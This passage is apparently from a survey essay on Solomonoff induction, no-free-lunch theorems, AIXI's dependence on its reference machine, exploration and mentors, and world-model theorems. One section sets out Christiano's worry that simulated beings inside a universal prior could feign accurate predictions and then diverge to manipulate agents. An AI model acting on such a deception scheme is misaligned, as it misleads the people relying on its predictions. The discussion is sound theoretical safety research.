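Weighting all sequences equally isn't neutral either. It gives infinite sequences that no program can print a total probability of 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who concludes that anyone with this prior is strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular. The fair coin is the only hypothesis such an agent considers, while the universal prior includes it as one of many.

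Wolpert defended his assumption of equal weighting by arguing that, among the many possible unequal weightings, as many favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument weights the weightings themselves equally, which repeats the disputed step. They also object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on users of an algorithm, asking them to show that the true weighting suits it, when he also needs to justify his own weighting.

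A weaker result holds without any averaging. Any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For a rule that predicts bits, one such situation is the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the rule's guess. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations better than others.

### What a preference for simplicity buys

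Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with the universal prior and prove that some learner's expected error then falls below 50%. Their proof relies on the labelling in which every case is a "yes". This labelling has such a short program that its weight stays above a fixed level as the number of cases grows, while the weight of each rival that fits the same examples keeps shrinking. A learner that has seen only "yes" should therefore guess "yes". They call the result "extremely weak", since an error rate of 49.999% would satisfy it.

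They get a much stronger result when they assume that the true labelling is simple. Their learner picks the simplest labelling that fits the examples. If the examples are a small random sample of all the cases, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly twice the true labelling's complexity in bits, divided by the number of examples. This leaves out some constants, which they put at a few hundred bits. For a million cases, a 5,000-bit labelling and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 10%.

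The sample does have to be random. In one of their examples, the cases are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, each labeled with its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight, from 0000 to 0111, every label is 0, so the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With a random half of the numbers, the learner would very probably find the right rule.

Searching is harder than labelling. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider an agent that tests points one at a time to find the highest value of an unknown function, as a drug company might test mixtures of chemicals. Under the universal prior, some search methods beat others if there are enough points. But for every method, including those no computer could run, the expected number of tests grows in proportion to the number of points.

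The problem comes mainly from functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, like a needle in a haystack. With a million points, specifying where the needle is takes about 20 bits, while specifying a function with random 0/1 values takes about a million. Needle functions are therefore simple, and the universal prior gives them a lot of weight as a group. But testing an empty point reveals almost nothing about where the needle is. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, any method needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it.

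Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the constant of proportionality may be as small as $2^{-100}$. Still, a universal prior can make a problem easy to describe without making it easy to solve, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### Learners that take their bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no single rule for drawing conclusions from data alone works everywhere, but they argue that most standard learning methods also need a set of assumptions as input. Bayesian learning is the clearest case, since Bayes' rule gives no answer without a prior. We can then prove that a method does well relative to its assumptions, and that cross-validation is better than its opposite, without proving that the assumptions are true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise finds a justification relative to the assumptions,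 but no absolute justification for any set of them.

This approach draws on philosophers who think Hume was wrong to look for a single assumption behind all induction. Elliott Sober argues that every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". (Every child has a mother, but no one woman is the mother of every child.) Researchers defend particular assumptions about the case they are studying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this doesn't defeat the sceptic, because those assumptions need support too, and it usually comes from earlier inductions with assumptions of their own.

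A chemist chooses assumptions about a reaction by drawing on what chemists already know. An agent with no specific facts, such as AIXI, has nothing to draw on, so it needs a single set of assumptions for every environment it might face. Whether one set can work for all of them is partly an empirical question.

### Simplicity in data and in neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one bias can work well on many problems, because real data are far simpler than random data. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields. The compressed labels, together with the network and the code to run it, took up far less space than the originals. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much, so the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem describes the problems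 people actually work on very poorly.

They also found that neural networks share the preference for simplicity. Networks designed for images could learn from tables of ad clicks and airline delays that the researchers had reshaped into pictures with no meaningful spatial pattern. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was much more likely to produce number sequences with short formulas than with complicated ones, and its larger versions showed the preference more strongly. Even untrained language models with random settings had some of this bias, which must come from their design because they had seen no data.

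Chris Mingard and colleagues measured the bias more directly in 2025. They repeatedly set the parameters of a simple network at random and recorded which yes/no function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its length after compression by the Lempel–Ziv method, a relative of the one used for zip files. They saw a resemblance between this pattern and Solomonoff's prior.

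The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that the experiment reveals a match between certain networks and one particular compression method. He finds the measurement interesting but thinks that calling this method a stand-in for "the" universal measure of simplicity adds little, because there are infinitely many universal measures and they can disagree.

### A fact about the world, or a convention?

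The grue problem shows how two universal priors can disagree. Suppose that on one reference machine "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits, while "all emeralds are grue" (green before 2050 and blue afterwards) takes 50 because its program has to specify the year 2050. These lengths are made up for the example. The machine's prior then favours green by $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. But a second machine might have built-in terms for grue and its opposite, "bleen" (blue before 2050 and green afterwards). Its program for green would have to specify "grue until 2050, then bleen", so the odds could be a billion to one the other way. Both machines are universal, and no emerald examined before 2050 can settle which has the better prior.

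*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that for any finite body of background information, there is a universal machine with that information already built in. A designer could therefore hide an encyclopedia in a universal prior, not just a colour word. The paper recommends that everyone agree on a minimal machine and state any additional information separately. But this requires a way to tell which machines are minimal, and measuring a machine's size requires another machine.

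A machine with an encyclopedia inside can be universal even under a stricter definition of the term. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares two definitions. Kolmogorov's requires only that the machine's shortest descriptions are never longer than any other machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff's, the stricter one, requires that the machine can run any other machine's programs unchanged once a fixed string precedes them.

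In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine, but his method could not produce one. A universal computer given random input will sometimes start to imitate another, which may in turn imitate a third. Müller treated this as a random walk from machine to machine. Stable long-run frequencies in the walk would have provided a weighting of the machines that nobody had to choose. Contrived machines might have received little weight, since others would rarely imitate them by chance. The walk has no such frequencies, however, because Müller was able to construct an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that approaches 1, so the walk can move along the chain forever.

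Averaging over the reference machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and shows that the result is equivalent to an ordinary universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that Solomonoff's method replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine.

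In 2014, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed that an agent should learn its reference machine, adjusting it until the environment and the agent's successful policies have short programs. They treated Occam's razor as an instruction to find a language in which the world looks simple, not as a claim that the world is simple. Scientists do something similar when they invent better notation. But the agent needs data to judge which language is better, and it needs some bias to learn from the data, so it still needs an initial reference machine, even though the proposal lets it improve on that machine.

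According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in the field is to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for theorems about the long run, but less well for a predictor that someone has actually trained, because it only approximates the universal one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines what happens when the predictor is trained with one reference machine and tested on problems drawn according to another. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, the guarantee keeps its form, but the term for the approximation error can grow by a factor of $4^c$, which is about a million for a difference of only 10 bits. The real loss may be far smaller, but a guarantee that weak is of little use.

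Whether simplicity is a fact or a convention seems to depend on how much data there is. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description's length, which is negligible for a set of images that compresses from 80 million bits to 20 million. So Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real data are compressible is a fact about the world, and it would hold on any ordinary machine. But the choice between green and grue depends on a difference of 30 bits, which a change of machine can easily reverse.

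Rathmanner and Hutter argue that universal induction needs only the assumption that the environment has some structure, without specifying which kind. They add that if the no-free-lunch theorems applied to the real world, general intelligence would be futile, which contradicts our experience. This is a good reason to reject Wolpert's equal weighting in practice, but it doesn't answer Hume's objection to induction, because all the data we have compressed come from the past.

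### Does the simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to the claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. The proof that the predictor succeeds requires the true source to have positive weight, but that weight need not come from the length of a program.

To see why, we can list all the computable sequences in any order and give the $n$th sequence weight $1/(n(n+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1. If the true sequence is number 1,000 on the list, its weight is about one in a million, or $2^{-20}$. The halving argument from the previous section then shows that the predictor makes fewer than 20 mistakes. The limit for the 1,000th sequence would be the same even if the list ran from absurd sequences to sensible ones.

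A defender of Occam's razor can point out that infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if they eventually shrink. Sequences far down the list therefore get less weight than those near the top, which looks like a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg would agree, but only because the list defines what counts as simple. He also cites a theorem that the same class of universal priors results if random programs come from a biased coin instead of a fair one. With a biased coin, a program's weight depends on its mix of zeros and ones as well as its length, so a shorter program is not always more probable.

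Sterkenburg also thinks the universal predictor is no help as an ideal for engineers to approach. Any predictor a computer can run will fail on some computable sequence, so every practical approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Any such predictor also counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as you can". Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study the biases their methods have and ask which problems those biases suit.

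This criticism undermines the idea that the limits on mistakes make simplicity a guide to truth, but not the limits themselves, which hold on every machine.

### Could a simple hypothesis contain schemers?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that simulated beings could manipulate a universal prior's predictions. A short program could simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve inside it. If they worked out that agents elsewhere rely on a universal prior, they could make their program's output match those agents' observations for a long time and then diverge when they chose. Their program might even be shorter than the true one, which has to specify both the laws of our universe and whose observations to print. The halving argument partly answers this worry, since such programs can't mislead the predictor more times than there are bits in the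 true program, but a single well-timed mistake could still do great harm. The simulated beings would also have to calculate our observations inside their own universe, which might take enormous computation, so a prior that penalised slow programs would make the scheme less likely to work.

### What the agent can't do without

If prior knowledge includes information the designer builds in, then a universal prior is knowledge to the extent that it fits the environment. On the machine with green built in, the prior's 30-bit advantage for green prevents a mistake in 2050 if emeralds stay green and causes one if they turn blue. In either case, the agent has no facts about emeralds, only a tendency to expect some things more than others.

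An agent can therefore begin without specific facts, but it must begin with some inductive bias. The closest it could come to having none would be to treat every possible continuation as equally likely. Even with unlimited computing power and a record of a billion green emeralds, such an agent would put the chance that the next one is green at 50%.

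## Why does acting require more prior knowledge than predicting?

A universal predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, and the limits on its mistakes depend on this. An agent that acts sees only what followed from the action it took, not what would have followed from the others. For example, someone who always drives to work by the same road learns nothing about the other roads.

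In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain that AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate for the policy it follows, with few errors in total, much as in pure prediction. Its forecasts for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Those predictions also converge to the truth, even in a changing world, if the true universe is among the agent's candidates. But this convergence applies to the actions and percepts that occur, and doesn't guarantee correct predictions about what an untried action would have led to.

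### A lock with 30 switches

An agent faces a lock with 30 switches, each of which can be up or down. Exactly one of the $2^{30}$ settings opens it, and the agent gets no reward until the lock opens. Like the needle functions described earlier, this environment has a short program, consisting of a few lines of code and the 30-bit combination.

Predicting the correct positions of the lock's 30 switches is easy. A predictor guesses the position of each switch in turn, sees the correct position after each guess, and makes at most 30 mistakes. The agent has to set all the switches and pull the handle, and if the lock stays shut, it learns only that this setting was wrong. If all settings are equally likely, no method does better than trying them one after another, which takes about 537 million tries on average, or 17 years at one try per second.

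| Bits of the combination known in advance | Most mistakes by the predictor | Average number of tries by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 537 million |
| 10 | 20 | 524,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 513 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

Each bit of prior knowledge lowers the predictor's limit by one mistake but halves the agent's work. Computing power doesn't help the agent either, but better feedback would. If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into the right position, the agent could test the switches one by one and open it after about 30 tests. The program for the clicking lock is hardly any longer than the program for the silent one, so the length of the shortest program is a poor guide to how long an agent needs.

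### Two doors

The lock costs the agent only time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis, contains an example of Hutter's in which the agent can lose everything. An agent stands in front of two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 0 in every later step and the right door to a reward of 1 in every later step. A second world is the mirror image of the first. (Researchers call the two destinations hell and heaven. Hell is the extreme case of a trap, a state with low reward that the agent can't leave.)

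The usual measure of loss is regret, the reward that the best policy for the true world would have collected minus the reward that the agent collects. After $m$ steps, an agent that goes left has a regret of zero in the mirror world and $m$ in the original. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an average regret of $m/2$ in both. No agent, including AIXI, keeps its regret small in both worlds.

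A predictor that had to guess which door is good would make at most one mistake. An agent that goes through the wrong door also learns which one was good a step later, but by then it can no longer use the information. Its entire future therefore depends on having that one bit before it acts.

A window in each door would solve the problem if looking through it were safe, but an agent with no knowledge of its environment can't tell that looking is safer than walking in.

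### The dogmatic prior

Our world may contain few such doors, but an agent's prior can lead it to expect them everywhere. Leike and Hutter used this to construct the dogmatic prior, a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy you choose.

Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as "always do nothing", and let $\xi$ be the ordinary universal mixture of environments. Then define a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ returns percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it returns a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture combines the two, with a small number $\varepsilon$ that sets how extreme the prior is:

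$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing environment starts with ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so its share of the total is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. While the agent follows $\pi$, both give the same probability to every percept, so the share is still 0.91 after a million steps, just as emeralds examined before 2050 can't change the odds between green and grue.

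Now suppose the agent considers departing from $\pi$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy here is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The departure leads to hell with probability 0.91, in which case its value is 0. Otherwise its value is at most 1, so its expected value is at most 0.09.

Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, because the two agree as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the expected average reward under $\xi$ is above 0.1, following $\pi$ is better than any departure, so AIXI takes the action that $\pi$ prescribes. A single departure followed by a positive reward would rule out $\nu$ for good, but the agent can depart only when the reward it expects from following $\pi$ is so low that it has little to lose.

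Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit that it predicts correctly. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. This is well above the threshold, so AIXI keeps following $\pi$ and does worse than an agent that tosses a coin. AIXI can still work out the sequence, because with only two possible answers, a missing reward reveals the correct bit. It keeps giving wrong answers because it expects to end up in hell if it corrects them.

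Leike's thesis has a version of the construction that pairs each ordinary environment with a punishing twin. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the twin has at least nine times the original's weight.

### How different is a bad machine from a good one?

Each of these priors belongs to a reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculated that programs for the ordinary machine need a translator of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

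| Expected reward above which AIXI obeys $\pi$ ($\varepsilon$) | Share of the punishing environment | Most that a departure is worth | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 10 |

By the halving argument, the change of prior in the first row adds at most four or five mistakes to a predictor's total over an infinite future. The same change can determine AIXI's behaviour for its whole lifetime, which is why the invariance theorem has no counterpart for agents.

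A designer cannot exclude all such machines by accepting only those with short translators in both directions. A translator from the dogmatic machine back to the ordinary one only has to describe the ordinary machine, $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$, and both the policy "do nothing" and the value $\varepsilon = 0.1$ have short descriptions.

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The machine that defines the prior treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. If the $k$th bit is a 1, the machine flips the agent's $k$th action before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so for every environment that rewards a 1 in the next step, an equally weighted one rewards a 0. The agent may work out the earlier bits of the mask, but the next bit is independent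 of them. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

This prior is easier to dismiss because the translator is $m$ bits long, or more than four billion bits for the $2^{32}$-step lifetime Hutter imagines. The machine also has no programs shorter than $m$ bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

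Leike's thesis gives another case, where the translator has length zero. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, runs a program only after finding a formal proof that the program doesn't overestimate its expected reward. Leike changed the reference machine so that it would output an impossible value if it ever found a contradiction in arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the changed machine always gives the same output as the original. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, so the proofs that AIXI*tl* needs don't exist and it never runs a program.

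### Who counts as intelligent, and who counts as optimal

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy and is scored on the ordinary reference machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, which is that of an agent that uses all of AIXI's planning to minimise its reward.

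It is just as easy to leave AIXI unchanged and choose a prior for the intelligence measure that gives it a low score. Consider a world in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If a universal prior gives this world a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Under another prior, the policy "do nothing" scores very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

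Pareto optimality doesn't involve weights, but it isn't a way around this, because Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. To see why every policy does, suppose that some other policy seems to dominate a policy $\pi$. At some point the two must choose different actions after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$.

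The theory therefore can't rank policies for acting until someone decides which environments matter more, and an agent that knows nothing about its environment has no basis for deciding.

### Exceptions, and the appeal to a reasonable prior

Dogmatic priors don't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the example with every third bit, such an agent sometimes knows that the answer prescribed by $\pi$ is wrong and will earn nothing, so it loses nothing by giving the other answer. Once it gets a reward for that answer, it can rule out the punishing environment. Leike and Hutter say such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. But it also can't plan, so it would never climb the playground slide described earlier.

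The other exception concerns ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything relevant about the past, and the process is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other. If an agent considers only environments of this kind with finitely many states, none of its hypotheses contains a hell. Leike's thesis also requires the agent's effective horizon (how far ahead rewards still matter to it) to keep growing. Exploring the whole environment takes a fixed number of steps, which eventually becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring.

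A more general reply, which has some merit, is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior and that a reasonable one would make the agent explore enough. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. In an everyday programming language, "this environment, except that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell" is a longer program than "this environment". If the extra clause takes 30 bits, the punishing version starts with about a billionth of the plain version's weight, and the threat hardly affects the agent's decisions. An AIXI built on such a language would probably explore a lot, although no general theorem guarantees it.

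How much an agent should explore depends on how dangerous its world is. An agent can find out whether an unfamiliar mushroom is edible by eating it. Whether it should do so depends on how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous, and without other evidence that probability comes from the prior. A prior that leads the agent to try every harmless lever may also lead it to eat the mushroom. A reasonable prior, in this sense, is one whose estimates of danger roughly match the actual dangers, so it is a form of prior knowledge.

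### Can exploration replace knowledge?

Even under a reasonable prior, AIXI may stop exploring too early to find the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to B never giving a reward and 1/4 to B giving rewards from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting times. It gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the previous step's.

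At the start, the agent should try B. If B gives a reward, the agent can keep pulling it, and if not, it goes back to A one step late. The expected value is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, against 0.5 for always pulling A. But suppose the agent pulls B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B never gives a reward is now 102/103, or about 99%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to A and stays there. If B starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out, and it will get half the reward it could have had.

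Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has this problem under every universal prior. Leike's thesis gives a version of the proof. In one environment, staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while exploring requires a detour without reward. The detours get longer over time, so a detour that starts at step $t$ is worth at most $1/t$. If AIXI made infinitely many detours, its predictions for its own policy would become accurate, so the reward it expects at the start of a detour would shrink towards zero. But the true environment is deterministic, so the weight AIXI gives it never falls below the starting weight $w$. AIXI can therefore always expect at least $w/2$ from staying put, which eventually exceeds the expected reward from a detour, so it stops exploring after some step $T$. In another environment, identical up to $T$, detours after that step lead to heaven, and AIXI misses out on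 half of the available reward forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

We could require an agent to avoid this by being asymptotically optimal. In the strong version of this property, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero over time in every environment on its list. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

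Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, showed that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row. Now change the environment so that, from that time on, the third consecutive "down" and every further one gives a reward of 1. The agent never chooses "down" often enough in a row to discover the change. With a discount of 0.9 per step, always choosing "down" would now be worth 0.81, but the agent gets 0.5.

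The weak version is achievable, but only by agents that no computer can run exactly, and only if their horizons don't grow too fast. Any agent that a computer can run fails in an environment that rewards only the actions it doesn't choose, much like the predictor whose every guess is wrong. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each proper exploration takes up a fixed fraction of its life so far, so the average gap never shrinks to zero.

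Leike's thesis notes that the negative result for the strong version applies only to deterministic policies. The proof relies on a time after which the agent never chooses three "downs" in a row, and an agent that explores at random may have no such time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent of this kind, Inq, which achieves the strong version as long as its horizon is bounded. The paper tentatively conjectures that no agent with an unbounded horizon can.

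Inq decides when to explore by estimating how much it would learn. Similarly, BayesExp, an earlier agent by Lattimore and Hutter, behaves like AIXI until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, and then explores for an entire effective horizon. If the prior contains only finite uncertainty, exploration must become rare. With 100 bits of uncertainty, for instance, there can be on average no more than 1,000 exploration phases that are each expected to yield at least a tenth of a bit. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, so the agent never rules out exploring again.

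Thompson sampling is a simpler method that dates back to research on slot machines. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If the environment it drew was too optimistic, the rewards are lower than expected and the agent learns from them. The agent also keeps some probability on the true environment, so it repeatedly draws that environment and follows the best policy for it. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, averaged over all the ways its history could turn out, shrinks to zero.

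These agents find what AIXI misses, but they can lose a lot of reward while searching. In an example from Leike's thesis (with numbers chosen for illustration), a safe lever gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other levers gives 1 while the rest give nothing. AIXI takes the 0.99. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless levers on average to gain an extra 0.01 per step. Asymptotic optimality also has no deadline, so an agent could waste its first trillion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Exploration can therefore replace knowledge of the 30-switch lock, but it takes half a billion tries.

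### Agents that try everything

With the two doors, exploration doesn't work even slowly. Asymptotic optimality doesn't capture this failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from the agent's current position. All policies are equally bad in hell, so an agent that has walked in is acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter noted this when they introduced the definition. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the example of an agent that kills itself in the first step and never gets any reward afterwards, yet satisfies the strong version of the definition.

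Worse, Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will seek out such states if it has the chance. Their proof starts by showing, in a lemma called "Try Everything", that a strongly optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If it tried a plan only, say, 50 times, it would be ignoring an environment that has behaved exactly like the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. That environment is computable, so an agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't ignore it.

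Suppose the agent repeatedly gets the opportunity to try a plan that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it will make infinitely many attempts. With probability 1, it either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can't harm itself in any way must have very little freedom of action. They mention mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm. The result is slightly weaker for agents with only the weak version of the property.

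The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to obtain near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. For the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far, the conclusion holds without this assumption. It also holds however we define destruction. But the theorem concerns an infinite future and gives no timescale, so it would allow an agent to repeat a deadly experiment only once in a billion years, which would pose little practical danger.

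One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. AIXI might not, and for this reason Cohen and colleagues consider its willingness to stop exploring reasonable. So Orseau's result isn't clearly a point against AIXI. But AIXI will stop before a fatal experiment only if its prior and its observations so far make the danger look serious enough, and it can't check that in advance.

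### Recoverable environments and mentors

One way to avoid this problem is to put the agent in an environment where it can't do lasting damage. Leike's thesis calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a long time, and then switches to the best policy, ends up with almost the same prospects as one that followed the best policy all along. A game that restarts after every defeat is nearly recoverable. In recoverable environments, and with a suitable discount, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

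Learning can still take a long time. For ergodic Markov decision processes, the thesis cites an upper bound on regret that grows with the square root of time, multiplied by the number of states and by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With 1,000 states, 10 steps between them and two actions, this bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 200 million steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

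Cohen and colleagues list several other methods for keeping the agent away from danger while it learns, such as training a driving agent in a simulator or allowing only actions that the agent can probably undo. These methods all depend on prior knowledge. A simulator contains its designer's knowledge of roads and cars, and an agent that avoids irreversible actions must be able to recognise them.

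A mentor can also supply the missing knowledge. Leike's thesis gives reason to expect this to work, since a Bayesian agent that explores too little can still learn to act optimally if its history comes from a policy that explores enough. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee on this principle. It maximises expected reward as AIXI does, but it never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action, and it then observes the mentor's choice and the result.

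They proved that Mentee, if its horizon is bounded, eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never discover a policy much better than anything its mentor would try. It also holds only in the limit, so by itself it doesn't rule out a fatal mistake early on, when Mentee acts on its own judgement.

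Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger result for a narrower setting, with finitely many states that the agent can observe directly. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite, however long it runs. This result doesn't apply to environments in which the same state may never occur twice.

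All of this relies on a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disastrous actions, so an agent learning to fly needs a pilot and one learning surgery needs a surgeon. If the mentor can also recognise dangerous actions, the agent could explore freely while the mentor vetoes them. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement where it's possible. But they believe that in complex environments, people avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

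## Must a capable agent end up with a model of its environment?

A universal agent that survives its early mistakes soon learns a great deal. Perhaps some other kind of agent could do well for its whole life without forming a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a view like this in his 1991 article "Intelligence without representation". He thought the world was its own best model, so a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need an internal copy.

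Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that a model needn't capture every aspect of the environment. Here, a model means any information inside an agent that you could use to predict the consequences of its actions, whether or not it looks like a map or a simulator.

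### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome rarely varies.

The title overstates the theorem. Suppose a regulator sees the state of the system and then responds. Varying its response to the same state can only spread out the outcomes, so a consistent response is at least as good. The theorem therefore shows that some optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to responses as a model.

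But the mapping can be trivial. Suppose a regulator must keep a room quiet, and closing the window blocks all noise. Closing the window every time is optimal and perfectly consistent, yet it requires no information about the street. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) remarks that it takes some imagination to get the popular lesson from the theorem, citing a 2021 critique by John Wentworth. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a heating system that holds a house at a constant 50°C has zero entropy.

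### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt wanted a theorem to justify the slogan. In their setting, an agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that has no effect on the environment. The environment is a network of variables, some of which cause others. Someone changes the network, for example by forcing a variable to take a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then choose well without retraining.

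"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent chooses optimally after every change to the variables in its environment, and after every random mixture of those changes, its choices almost always determine the whole causal network behind its payoff. That network includes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

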